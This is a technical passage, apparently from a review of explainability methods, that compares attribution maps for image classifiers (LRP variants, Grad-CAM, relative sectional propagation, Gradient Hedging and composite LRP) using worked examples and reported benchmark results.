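CLRP1 now ranks $h_1$ first, though its score was negative before. SGLRP keeps the order but triples the score of $h_1$. Contrastive Excitation Backprop does worst. The dog class still has no negative weights, so its map is the same as the ordinary one and now assigns 45% to $h_3$, the cat's own neuron. The plain difference still works because each class starts from its own logit, so the contribution of $5h_3$ is added once and subtracted once, and cancels. If the last layer had negative weights, even the plain difference would need the plain-proportion rule, since the z+ rule would drop part of the contributions.

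### Are logit maps meaningless?

Srinivas and Fleuret show that a classifier's behaviour does not determine what a logit map looks like. They conclude from this that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own, but that goes too far, since a map can still explain a logit correctly.

Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why logit gradients so often look sensible if they could be arbitrary. They suggest that each logit acts as an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical the image is of the class. The gradient of the dog logit would then show what makes the image look more like a typical dog, which may differ from what separates dogs from cats. To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on small images with an extra loss term that pushed the implicit density toward the real distribution of the data. The gradient maps became more structured, and pushing the density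 away from the real distribution made them less structured. The network with the more structured maps was a worse classifier, with an accuracy of 72.20% compared with 78.01% without the extra term.

An object's whole outline can make it typical of its class, even when only a small part sets it apart from a close competitor. This fits what Wang and Wang concluded from their experiments, that maps of the logit locate objects better and maps of the probability show contrast better. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found that gradient methods and methods like Integrated Gradients localised better with logits, although the Grad-CAM family tended to do better with probabilities.

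Srinivas and Fleuret also recommend that perturbation tests record the probability or the accuracy instead of the logit. CLRP's patch test recorded an output neuron's activation, which in that paper usually means the logit. If it means the logit here, the test scores counted evidence that CLRP deliberately removes, which makes CLRP's lead over LRP a little more impressive.

### What the training loss changes

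In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) examined how the training loss affects attribution maps. They took networks pre-trained in several ways and trained only the classification layer. They trained one version of this layer with cross-entropy, the usual loss for a softmax, and another with binary cross-entropy, which applies a sigmoid to each logit and treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question.

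They first built two softmax classification layers that gave identical predictions on every image. The second layer's weights for each class were the first layer's plus the same fixed vector. They then made LRP maps for "bighorn" on a grid of photographs of different classes and measured how much of the positive relevance fell on the bighorn photograph. The share was 65.7% for one layer and 11.9% for the other.

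Binary cross-entropy doesn't allow this freedom, because raising the logits of the wrong classes increases the loss. Gairola and colleagues expected it to push the layer toward class-specific features. On ResNet-50, the share of positive LRP relevance in the right cell rose for all four of these ways of training the frozen part:

| Training of the frozen layers | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
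|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

The first three methods learn from images without labels, and CLIP learns from images with captions. A map spread evenly over a two-by-two grid would score 25%. Vision transformers also improved, and their accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM were exceptions, as they did not improve consistently on ordinary networks.

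Changing a single layer produces large gains, but it is less certain that the free shift explains them. The two equivalent layers show what a shift can do, but Gairola and colleagues constructed them by hand, and ordinary training may not produce anything similar. For a linear layer, the cross-entropy gradient for class $s$ is $(p_s-t_s)\,a$, where $p_s$ is the predicted probability of the class, $t_s$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is the layer's input. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the class weight vectors at its initial value, which is usually close to zero on average. The common penalty on large weights shrinks the sum further.

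This would also explain why Wang and Wang, and later Eriksson and colleagues, found that mean contrast hardly changes a Grad-CAM map. If the weights sum to zero over $c$ classes, the average over the competing classes is $-w_t/(c-1)$, and subtracting it only multiplies the target's weights by $c/(c-1)$, an increase of about half a percent for 200 bird species. A logit from ordinary softmax training is then already close to a contrast with the average class. Both groups instead attribute the small change to the division by the number of competing classes.

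So binary cross-entropy probably helps more by lowering the weights of features common to many images, which cross-entropy doesn't do, than by preventing a random drift. In a problem with a thousand classes, almost every label is "no", so these features acquire negative weights for most classes and receive less positive relevance. This is an inference from the two losses, since the experiment compared only the resulting maps.

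### Sigmoid networks

The argument about adding $g$ does not apply to networks with a separate sigmoid for each class, which people use when an image can have several labels. Subtracting 10 from all three logits in the small network gives 2, 1 and −8. A softmax still gives dog 73% and cat 27%. With sigmoids, dog falls from nearly 100% to 88%, cat from nearly 100% to 73%, and car from 88% to 0.03%. Each sigmoid probability determines its logit, so adding any nonzero function to the logits changes the outputs.

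Explaining the logit or the probability also makes almost no difference for a gradient map in such a network. The derivative of a sigmoid gives

$$\nabla p_t=p_t(1-p_t)\,\nabla y_t,$$

which is the logit's map with a different brightness. Wang and Wang make a related point about problems with two classes. A single sigmoid logit plays the same role as the difference between two softmax logits, so it already contains the contrast between "dog" and "not dog".

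Subtracting one map from the other still explains why a sigmoid network scored "dog" higher than "cat", but the two labels no longer compete. In a photograph of a person on a bicycle, the labels "person" and "bicycle" are both correct, and the handlebars may raise both scores. Subtracting the "bicycle" map from the "person" map would then remove evidence that did raise the probability of "person".

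The sigmoid also does not solve the original problem with the z+ rule. The rule still averages relevance at every layer below the outputs, and maps for different classes can still look alike. CLRP can make them differ, though the softmax argument no longer justifies its penalty. SGLRP, if derived afresh for a sigmoid, reduces to ordinary LRP. The probability of "person" does not depend on the logit of "bicycle", so every competing class starts with zero relevance.

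## Starting from class-specific gradients at a late layer

Contrastive methods try to remove what the backward pass has already blended. Another option is to use the ordinary signed gradient for the fully connected layers, which mix all positions at once. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the target's logit down to the last convolutional layer and stops there. Relative sectional propagation (RSP) and Gradient Hedging continue from that layer to the pixels, and attribution-guided factorisation brings in the gradient at every layer.

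### Grad-CAM

In a late convolutional layer, let $x_{pk}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, with $Z$ positions in all. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute one weight per channel for the target class and use the weights to add up the channels:

$$a_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_{pk}},\qquad M_p=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k a_k\,x_{pk}\Big).$$

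Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its neurons respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and still have a position in the image, which the fully connected layers lose. The final maximum with zero drops positions that count against the class. They assumed that these positions mostly belong to other objects, and reported that without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target. Reversing the sign of the gradient produces a map of the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class.

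To see why this separates classes, suppose that the three hidden neurons of the small network are averages over two positions in the picture, one containing the dog and the other the cat. The fur channel has activation 10 at both positions. The dog channel has 4 at the dog's position and 0 at the cat's, and the cat channel has the reverse. The averages are still 10, 2 and 2, so the logits are still 12 for dog and 11 for cat.

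| Weights | Dog map (dog side, cat side) | Cat map (dog side, cat side) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7, 5 | 4.5, 6.5 |
| With −1 for the other animal's channel | 7, 3 | 2.5, 6.5 |
| With −1, then absolute values | 7, 7 | 6.5, 6.5 |

The shared fur channel still dominates, but the peak is on the right animal each time. Negative weights widen the gap, and taking absolute values removes it, which fits Khakzar and colleagues' result on VGG16.

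In the first two rows, each map adds up to its logit. Apart from the bias, this holds for any network that averages each channel and then applies a single linear layer, as ResNet-50 does. Before the final maximum, Grad-CAM divides the logit of such a network exactly among positions. The division is only approximate for VGG16, because its three fully connected layers let the gradient differ from position to position, and Grad-CAM averages these differences away. If a channel has activation 4 on both sides, with gradient 0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right, it adds to the score on the left and subtracts from it on the right. But its average gradient is 0, so it contributes nothing to the map.

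The single weight per channel may also explain why Grad-CAM gets worse at separating classes in shallower layers, which Selvaraju and colleagues observed on ResNets. A channel that detects edges responds to both the dog and the cat, and its one weight scales both responses equally.

Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, but Grad-CAM still located the dog. They called this robustness. Grad-CAM explains a class's logit, and the class's probability can collapse because another logit rose, so the map may well have been right about the boxer logit. It could still look like a failure, since it barely reflects a complete change in the network's decision and may not show why the network chose "airliner".

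### What the coarse map leaves out

VGG16's last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 positions. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, each position corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and software interpolates smoothly between positions to produce a full-size map. The map doesn't show which pixels inside a block mattered. The pixels that mattered may even lie outside the block, because each neuron in that layer receives input from a window 196 pixels wide. The map also doesn't explain what happens in any of the thirteen convolutional layers.

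Guided Grad-CAM adds detail without solving this problem. The detail comes from the Guided Backprop map, which hardly changes with the class, so the combined map shows the fine structure of the region Grad-CAM selected, not how the class score depends on that structure. Guided Grad-CAM does help people tell classes apart. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 crowd workers maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers were right for 61.23% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps and 44.44% of the Guided Backprop maps. The 61% is modest, since guessing between two objects would be right about 50% of the time.

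Selvaraju and colleagues checked faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and comparing the change in score with each map's ranking of the patches. The rank correlations were low for all three methods: 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for contrastive Excitation Backprop and 0.168 for Guided Backprop.

### Relative sectional propagation

Nam, Choi and Lee (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation*, wanted to keep Grad-CAM's class discrimination while continuing to the pixels. They thought that the contrastive methods left too much stray relevance in backgrounds, corners and watermarks. RSP begins with a Grad-CAM calculation that stops before the sum over channels, so every unit (one channel at one position) keeps its own value. It does this for the target $t$ and for each of $n$ competing classes $s$, which are normally the other classes that the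 network predicts for the image:

$$G^{t}_{pk}=\lambda\max\big(0,\;a^{t}_k\,x_{pk}\big),\qquad F_{pk}=n\,G^{t}_{pk}-\sum_{s}G^{s}_{pk}.$$

The factor $\lambda$ scales each class's map so that its highest value is 1. The comparison therefore depends on a single unit per class, a weakness Gu and colleagues had pointed out in dividing maps by their maximum. The scaled values are also no longer in logit units. If the network predicts only one class, $n$ is zero and the formula gives zero everywhere, so an implementation needs a special case.

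The difference $F$ is positive where a unit favours the target and negative where it favours a competitor. Both signs can occur at the same position. RSP therefore applies what Nam and colleagues call purging, which deletes every unit whose sign opposes the sum over channels at its position:

$$F'_{pk}=\begin{cases}F_{pk} & \text{if } \mathrm{sign}(F_{pk})=\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{k'}F_{pk'}\big)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

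If a position has channel values 3, −5 and 1, the sum is −1 and RSP keeps only the −5. RSP then scales the remaining values so that the positive ones add up to twice as much as the negative ones. The table shows these steps for a person and a dog, with "person" as the target. The values run up to 10 instead of 1 to make them easier to read.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
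| Person's position: target map | 5 | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Person's position: competing map | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Difference | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| After purging | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| After doubling the positives | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Dog's position: target map | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Dog's position: competing map | 1 | 10 | 2 | 13 |
| Difference | 3 | −5 | 1 | −1 |
| After purging | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The total $S$ is now $10-5=5$. Nam and colleagues argue for purging because the units at one position draw on mostly the same neurons in lower layers, and the most active of these neurons receive most of the relevance from every unit. If the 3, the −5 and the 1 all continued downward, they would largely cancel, leaving the dog only faintly negative. Their ResNet-50 example uses a photograph with "person" as the target and "dog" as the competitor. Without purging, the negative relevance moved from the dog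 to irrelevant places such as the corners.

Nam and colleagues also tested a version that starts from contrastive Excitation Backprop, with every other class competing with the target. It located objects better than the standard version on ResNet-50 and worse on VGG-16. They noticed that ResNet-50 sometimes assigned two labels to one object based on different features. The gradient maps for the two labels then overlap, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the object.

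### Propagating the two parts separately

RSP sends the positive relevance $P_j$ and the negative relevance $N_j$ down separately. It divides each among the inputs with replacement weights, $\nu^+$ for the positive part and $\nu^-$ for the negative part:

$$\hat R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,\nu^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\nu^+_{i'j}}\,P_j+\sum_j\frac{x_i\,\nu^-_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\nu^-_{i'j}}\,N_j.$$

The fractions for each unit add up to 1, so the positive and negative totals both stay the same. The preprint's fourth equation has $\nu^+$ in one place in the second term where $\nu^-$ belongs. This must be a mistake, because the printed term would lose the negative relevance or turn it positive, whereas according to the text the total does not change.

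The replacement weights themselves are stranger. Nam and colleagues define them through the gradient of a layer's output with respect to its weights, multiplied by the relevance above. But the derivative of a weighted sum with respect to a weight is just the input, whatever the weight is. For a single unit with positive relevance, this gives $\nu^+_{ij}=x_iP_j$, and each input's share becomes

$$\frac{x_i^2}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}^2}.$$

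The resulting rule does not include the learned weight. Suppose two inputs have activations 4 and 2, and learned weights 1 and 3. They contribute 4 and 6 to the unit, or 40% and 60%, but RSP gives them 80% and 20% of its relevance. In a convolutional layer the same weight applies at every position, so each replacement filter is a sum of the input patches under the channel's positive units, weighted by relevance. If the implementation follows the equations, the learned weights between the starting layer and the first layer (where RSP uses the z-beta rule) affect the map only through the activations.

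This would fit RSP's view, taken from RAP, that strongly active neurons should receive the most relevance. It also suggests that the starting map accounts for nearly all of the separation between classes. The rules applied below it favour the same active neurons for every class, but small convolution windows pass relevance only to nearby positions, so relevance that starts on the person stays near the person.

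The last step at each layer is the uniform shift. With $\Gamma$ active neurons in the layer, RSP doubles every score and subtracts an equal amount from each active neuron:

$$R_i=2\hat R_i-\frac{S}{\Gamma}\quad\text{if } x_i>0.$$

Inactive neurons have no relevance and stay at zero. Doubling raises the total to $2S$, and the subtraction removes $\Gamma\times S/\Gamma=S$, so the shift conserves relevance. For example, scores of 6, 0.4, 0.1 and −2.5 add up to 4. Doubling them and subtracting 1 from each gives 11, −0.2, −0.8 and −6, which also add up to 4.

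The two weakly positive neurons are now negative. In general, the shift reverses the sign of any score between zero and half the layer's average. Nam and colleagues intend this reversal to make the background negative. The procedure then repeats at the next layer, starting with purging. Purging changes the total each time, so the total is conserved across the whole pass only if the scores are rescaled afterwards.

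### Gradient Hedging and its objection to conservation

Nam and Lee's method, Gradient Hedging, drops the competing classes and starts from the target class's gradient alone. It keeps the negative values that RSP's first step sets to zero, so channels with negative gradients provide the opposition to the target.

Nam and Lee object that conservation does not ensure that relevance reflects the evidence. Most propagation rules divide relevance in fixed proportions, so if the logit doubles while the activations and weights stay the same, the heatmap looks the same. But the relevance scores do double, as they should if they are measured in units of the logit. The heatmap looks unchanged only because it is rescaled for display, so this is a better argument against the display than against conservation.

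Their other objection is that when positive and negative relevance have equal totals in the starting map, the sum is zero, and conserving it gives little information about how much support there was. Propagating both kinds downward leads to the cancellation that the RAP paper had criticized, while summing their absolute values breaks conservation. This objection is stronger because it shows that a conserved total can be uninformative, but it gives no reason to think that the conserved scores are wrong.

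Nam and Lee define evidence as the gap by which positive relevance exceeds negative relevance when both start with the same amount. The name comes from finance, where an investor hedges an asset by taking an opposite position. With $P$ and $N$ for the positive and negative parts of the gradient map $G$, and $T=\sum|G|$, the method sets

$$P'=P\,\frac{T}{\sum P},\qquad N'=N\,\frac{T}{|\sum N|},\qquad R=\gamma P'+N',\qquad 1\le\gamma\le 2.$$

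The user chooses $\gamma$, and lower values confine the positive relevance to a smaller area. The score for each neuron in the layer below is a sum of four parts, $R_i=C_i+A_i+U_i-\Psi_i$:

- $C$ divides the positive and negative relevance in proportion to $x_i|w_{ij}|$. The absolute value means that an input gains relevance of the same sign whether it excited or inhibited the unit above.
- $A$ divides $P'$ among the active inputs in proportion to $|w_{ij}|$, ignoring how active they are. Nam and Lee added it to make the map less sensitive to edges and watermarks.
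- $U$ divides $N'$ among the inactive inputs, also by $|w_{ij}|$.
- $\Psi$ is a uniform shift that takes $T$ in equal amounts from the active neurons.

Take one unit with relevance +12 and one with −12, $\gamma$ at 1, and three inputs with activations 8, 2 and 0:

| | $x_1=8$ | $x_2=2$ | $x_3=0$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to the positive unit | 1 | −2 | 1 | |
| Weights to the negative unit | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | |
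| $C$, from the positive unit | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| $C$, from the negative unit | −4 | −8 | 0 | −12 |
| $A$ | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| $U$ | 0 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Shift | −6 | −6 | 0 | −12 |
| Result | 2 | −2 | −12 | −12 |

The input $x_2$ inhibits the positive unit but receives 12 points of positive relevance from it, as many as $x_1$ does. The largest score by far goes to $x_3$, which was inactive and contributed nothing. Nam and Lee justify this by arguing that inactive neurons are the most irrelevant to a decision and that negative relevance should mark whatever is irrelevant.

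The total at each layer is $(\gamma-2)T$, so Gradient Hedging also keeps its total fixed, though at a value unrelated to the logit. (The paper writes the shift as $|\sum G|$, but its stated total requires $\sum|G|$.) At $\gamma=1$, the setting for the published heatmaps, the total is negative, which helps explain why the maps are so compact. On VGG-16 and PASCAL VOC, about 12% of the pixels had positive relevance, compared with about 28% for attribution-guided factorisation, 36% for RSP and at least 70% for Grad-CAM. The method omits the shift for one-by-one convolutions and ends with the z-beta rule.

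Nam and Lee's method later appeared under a new name in *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation With Attribution Equilibrium* (2025). The abstract no longer mentions hedging, but it still defines evidence as a gap and keeps the user's setting and the role for inactive neurons. The objection did not persuade everyone to give up conservation, as the title of Otsuki, Iida and colleagues' *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* shows.

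### Attribution-guided factorisation

Gur, Ali and Wolf (2020), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, distinguish between finding the pixels that affect a classification most and finding the pixels that the network identifies as part of the class. They say their method does the second. They blame earlier methods' failure to explain classes other than the top one on "saliency bias", the influence of strongly active neurons on the map.

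Their method, AGF for short, begins by replacing the logits with new scores. With $\sigma$ for the largest gap between the target's logit and any other, the new probabilities are

$$\hat y_s=\mathrm{softmax}_s\Big(y_t\,e^{-\frac12\left(\frac{y_s-y_t}{\sigma}\right)^2}\Big).$$

The target gets the highest score, and other classes score higher the closer their logits are to the target's. In the small network, "car" rises from almost nothing to 51% when it is the target, so the animals no longer dominate its gradient. The formula assumes a positive logit and ranks the target last if the logit is negative.

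The starting relevance is the last layer's input times the gradient of $\hat y_t$. At each convolutional layer below, AGF computes $C$ and $A$ much as Gradient Hedging does, and uses the sign of $C$ to divide the positions into foreground and background. It averages the channel values over each group, then describes every position as a mixture of the two averages. Positions that resemble the foreground more than the background score positively. AGF does this once for the activations, giving $F_x$, and once for the gradients, giving $F_{\nabla x}$. With $M$ for the positive part of activation times gradient averaged over channels, it adds

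$$r=A+F_{\nabla x}+\frac{F_x+M}{1+e^{-C}}$$

to $C$, and a uniform shift takes the total of $r$ back out. The denominator is the correction for saliency bias. It shrinks the terms that depend on the activations wherever $C$ is negative.

Gur and colleagues tested these components by masking the lowest-ranked pixels first and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better. The full method scored 38.9 and $C$ alone scored 38.2. Removing only $A$ lowered the score to 34.6, which is below $C$ alone, so the other additions lower the score when $A$ is absent. RAP scored 38.7 even though its maps ignore the class, so this test can show little benefit from AGF's class-specific parts when the target is the top prediction. With the true class as the target, AGF scored 40.0, Grad-CAM 39.4 and RAP 38.7.

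### What purging and shifting do to faithfulness

Purging deletes differences that the network's own activations and gradients produced. In the example, two of the dog's three channels favoured "person" over "dog", and the purged map leaves them out. On a network like ResNet-50, where contributions from the last convolutional layer add up, the dog's position has a net value of −1 in the difference map, which purging changes to −5. If the map is meant to show the position's effect on the comparison, the channels should be allowed to cancel, and purging prevents this.

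Purging also makes the map unstable. Suppose the channels are 3, −5 and 1.9. The sum is −0.1, so purging leaves −5. If the last channel rises to 2.1, the sum becomes 0.1 and purging leaves 5.1. A change of 0.2 in one channel turns strong opposition into strong support, and the lower layers receive relevance of the opposite sign.

The subtraction, like purging, hides support. Before it, the dog's position supplied 12 of the 28 points in the map for "person". Covering the dog could well lower the "person" logit, yet the finished map shows the dog as strongly negative. This would be easier to defend if the two labels competed, but Nam and colleagues remark that most networks in this setting do not learn objects as competing classes and instead evaluate the correct labels at the same time. The negative score therefore shows only that the dog's features mattered more to another label, not that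 the network used them to inhibit "person".

The uniform shift is less drastic within a single layer, but it has similar consequences. It turns weak support into negative relevance, which the next layer's purging and propagation then treat as real opposition. A faint but genuine cue, such as a small watermark that slightly raises the score, could therefore be marked as evidence against the class.

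The justification for both steps is that they keep the target positive and everything else negative all the way to the pixels. This is reasonable for locating objects, and the localisation results support it, but it does not show that the network used the positive regions or that the negative ones were irrelevant. To support purging, Nam and colleagues compare pictures but give no scores with and without it. They evaluated RSP as a whole by localisation and by randomising the network's weights, but ran no deletion or insertion test.

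Adding the shift to Nam and Lee's later method raised its pointing-game score, but the pointing game, too, tests only localisation. They also used it to test the scores for inactive neurons. Adding $A$ and $U$ to the version with the shift left the VGG-16 score unchanged across all images and raised it by 1.6 percentage points on difficult ones. They ran their insertion test only on the finished method, so it can't show whether any single step made the maps more faithful.

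One could test purging directly by setting the units it deletes to zero at the late layer, running the rest of the network forward, and recording the target and competing logits. If neither logit moved much, the deletion would be harmless, but if the target's lead fell, purging would be discarding real support for the target.

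## Choosing where to stop and which rule each layer gets

RSP purges and shifts relevance to keep a map class-specific from a late layer back to the pixels. Users can also avoid losing class information on the way by stopping at the late layer, or lose less of it by using different propagation rules in different parts of the network. The best option depends on where in the network a method loses this information.

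### Maps from different depths

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, made maps at many depths of VGG16 and ResNet50. They scored the maps with the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, with a separate score for difficult images, in which the target class covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. These are the best depths and scores on the difficult images:

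| Method | ResNet50: best depth | Score | VGG16: best depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | last of four stages | 82.3% | last convolutional layer | 74.0% |
| Gradient times activation | last stage | 81.9% | last convolutional layer | 74.5% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | last stage | 82.2% | last convolutional layer | 67.0% |
| Excitation Backprop | last stage | 71.5% | last convolutional layer | 57.8% |
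| Gradient | second stage | 70.3% | end of the fourth of five blocks | 66.4% |
| Guided Backprop | third stage | 67.9% | input | 53.0% |

Gradient times activation is gradient times input computed at a hidden layer. Like the other methods that use activations, it works best at the end of the convolutional layers. The plain gradient doesn't work there on ResNet50, because that network averages each channel over all positions before its final layer. This makes the gradient at the end of the last stage the same at every position, so it can't show which positions matter. In Rebuffi and colleagues' results, the input is the best depth for Guided Backprop on VGG16, although they write that the earliest layer is never the best place to compute a map.

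A simple linear classifier was trained on each layer's features to find out why late layers do better. Accuracy generally rose with depth, so features near the input respond similarly to dogs and cats. This especially hurts Grad-CAM, because its single weight per channel can't separate the two. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM did worse at most layers than always pointing at the centre of the image, which scores 42.4% on difficult images. Methods that keep a separate gradient for each position did better.

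Late layers have coarse grids, so Rebuffi and colleagues also tried combining the maps from all depths. The best combination raised the score of gradient times activation from 74.5% to 77.4% on VGG16 and from 81.9% to 83.8% on ResNet50, the highest scores of any method on difficult images. It lowered the VGG16 scores of both versions of Excitation Backprop. They seem to have picked the best layer and combination using the same images they report scores on, so differences of a point or two may not mean much.

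They measured class discrimination on 1,000 ImageNet images by correlating each image's VGG16 map for the highest-scoring class with its map for the lowest-scoring class. For Excitation Backprop and Guided Backprop, the correlation was close to 1 at every depth, so stopping at a late layer doesn't help if the method has already discarded the signs in the layers above. VGG16 has three fully connected layers above its last convolutional layer, and the z+ rule has blended the classes by the time relevance gets through them.

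Contrastive Excitation Backprop came closest to zero, which Rebuffi and colleagues considered ideal. Grad-CAM and gradient times activation had negative correlations, which they put down to the network having learned opposite relationships for the two classes. Part of this may come from what the maps explain. Their framework uses the gradient of the training loss, and for a target class $t$ this is the reverse of

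$$\nabla \log p_t=\nabla y_t-\sum_s p_s\nabla y_s.$$

If the top class has a probability of 0.9, the gradient for the lowest class contains −0.9 times the gradient of the top class's logit. The lowest class's map would look like a negative of the top class's map, regardless of what the network has learned about the lowest class.

Rebuffi and colleagues weakened the correlation for nearly every method by taking one small training step toward the target class before making the map. But the map then describes a slightly different network from the one the user wanted to explain.

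### Composite LRP

A user who wants a full decomposition can change the rule partway down instead of stopping. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe a recipe that LRP users had settled on informally, and call it composite LRP:

| Part of the network | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully connected layers, near the output | epsilon rule with a small epsilon |
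| Convolutional layers | alpha-beta rule, with alpha 1 or 2 |
| Input layer, sometimes the first few layers | flat rule or z-beta rule |

The fully connected layers need a signed rule because they mix all positions. Suppose the last convolutional layer has an activation $d=1$ at the dog's position and $c=1$ at the cat's. Two fully connected neurons compute $u_1=3d+2c$ and $u_2=2d+3c$, so both output 5. The dog logit is $3u_1-2u_2$ and the cat logit is $3u_2-2u_1$, so both logits are also 5.

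| Target and rule | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Dog's position | Cat's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, epsilon rule | 15 | −10 | 5 | 0 |
| Dog, z+ rule | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Cat, epsilon rule | −10 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Cat, z+ rule | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The dog logit simplifies to $5d$, so the cat's position has no effect on it. The epsilon rule reflects this because the two routes from the cat's position cancel. The z+ rule drops the negative route and gives the cat's position 40% of the relevance. Its two maps are more alike and less faithful than the epsilon rule's, so in this case there is no trade-off between class discrimination and faithfulness.

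Using the epsilon rule in every layer down to the input would keep the signs, but it would make the map of a deep network very noisy. The noise comes from gradient shattering, in which the gradient of a deep ReLU network varies so erratically that neighbouring pixels receive unrelated values. The alpha-beta rule gives a much less noisy map, and relevance that is already on the right object stays near it, as it does in RSP.

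The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, ignoring activations and weights. The more layers use it, the coarser the map becomes. Using it for the entire convolutional stack produces a blurry map much like that of Class Activation Mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. Such a map shows where the relevance was at the last convolutional layer, but not how the layers below used the pixels.

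### What Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured

Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared composite LRP with single rules on two image datasets. They used CaffeNet to make maps for about 15,000 image-class pairs from PASCAL VOC 2007, and VGG-16 to make maps for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They always chose a target class that annotators had marked in the image, whether or not the network predicted it.

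The basic measure was the share of positive relevance that falls inside the object's bounding box. A second version multiplies this share by the image's area divided by the box's area, which puts more weight on small objects. A map with the same relevance everywhere scores 1 on that version.

| Method | VOC: share | VOC: weighted | ImageNet: share | ImageNet: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha 2, flat input layer | 0.532 | 2.716 | 0.714 | 1.902 |
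| Composite, alpha 1, flat input layer | 0.535 | 2.598 | 0.690 | 1.704 |
| Plain proportion throughout | 0.480 | 2.128 | 0.632 | 1.347 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.470 | 1.943 | 0.710 | 1.640 |
| Alpha 2, beta −1 in their notation, throughout | 0.452 | 1.843 | 0.706 | 1.702 |
| z+ rule throughout | 0.403 | 1.486 | 0.699 | 1.609 |
| Same relevance everywhere | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 |

(The published ImageNet results have two rows labelled as the alpha-2 rule throughout. The other, with a share of 0.693 and a weighted score of 1.797, is probably the composite version without the flat rule.)

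On VOC, the composite versions beat the single rules by a wide margin. The ImageNet results are more mixed than the paper's claim that composite LRP "clearly outperforms other methods consistently" suggests. Measured by the unweighted share, the alpha-1 composite does slightly worse than the z+ rule throughout, and the alpha-2 composite is barely ahead of Guided Backprop.

Composite LRP gains more on VOC than on ImageNet, which suggests that it helps by telling classes apart. VOC images often contain several classes, so a map that highlights every object scores lower. The ImageNet test has only one annotated class per image, so the same map loses little there. Depth also matters, since plain proportion beats the z+ rule on CaffeNet but loses to it on the deeper VGG-16, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to gradient shattering.

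They conclude that composite LRP improves both class discrimination and localisation with one modified backward pass. This challenges the idea that a user must choose between them. However, they didn't compare maps for two classes numerically, and their direct evidence of class discrimination is example pictures, such as a "tiger cat" beside a "Bernese mountain dog". They also say that the method places negative relevance precisely on features that contradict the class, but their measure counts only positive relevance.

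The connection to faithfulness is weaker. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked whether the networks relied mostly on the objects by covering either the object or the background with average colours. Covering the object lowered the logit more, especially for small objects. That justifies the measure on average. For any single image, though, the network may have used the background, and a faithful map would then score badly.

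### Attention and normalisation

The recipe depends on a network with convolutional layers at the bottom and fully connected ones at the top. A vision transformer (ViT) isn't built that way. It cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token collects information from the others and feeds the classifier. In every block of layers, each token computes a query, a key and a value. The attention layer compares queries with keys and mixes the values accordingly:

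$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad O=AV,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of each query. Every row of $A$ adds up to 1 and gives the weights with which one token draws on all the others. A block has several such attention heads, and skip connections add each layer's input to its output.

Using $A$ itself as the map can be misleading, because a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering for the class, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, points out. The token's value may be close to zero, or later layers may not use it. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all the blocks together, has the same problem. It also gives the same map for an image whichever class the user wants to explain, since the attention weights don't depend on that choice.

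Normalisation layers cause a different problem. A LayerNorm layer subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation. If a token has features 3 and 1, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the normalised features are 1 and −1. The first output is 1 whenever the first feature is larger than the second, so its gradient is zero and gradient times input assigns nothing to either feature. If we hold the standard deviation fixed at 1, the first output becomes $0.5x_1-0.5x_2$. The features then receive 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output.

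### One attention rule, step by step

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) gave an early method for propagating relevance from the target class through all the blocks. The method has four steps.

The method gives every attention weight in every block a relevance score by propagating relevance with a rule like z+, which keeps only positive contributions. Transformer activations can be negative, so the product of a negative activation and a negative weight also counts as a positive contribution.

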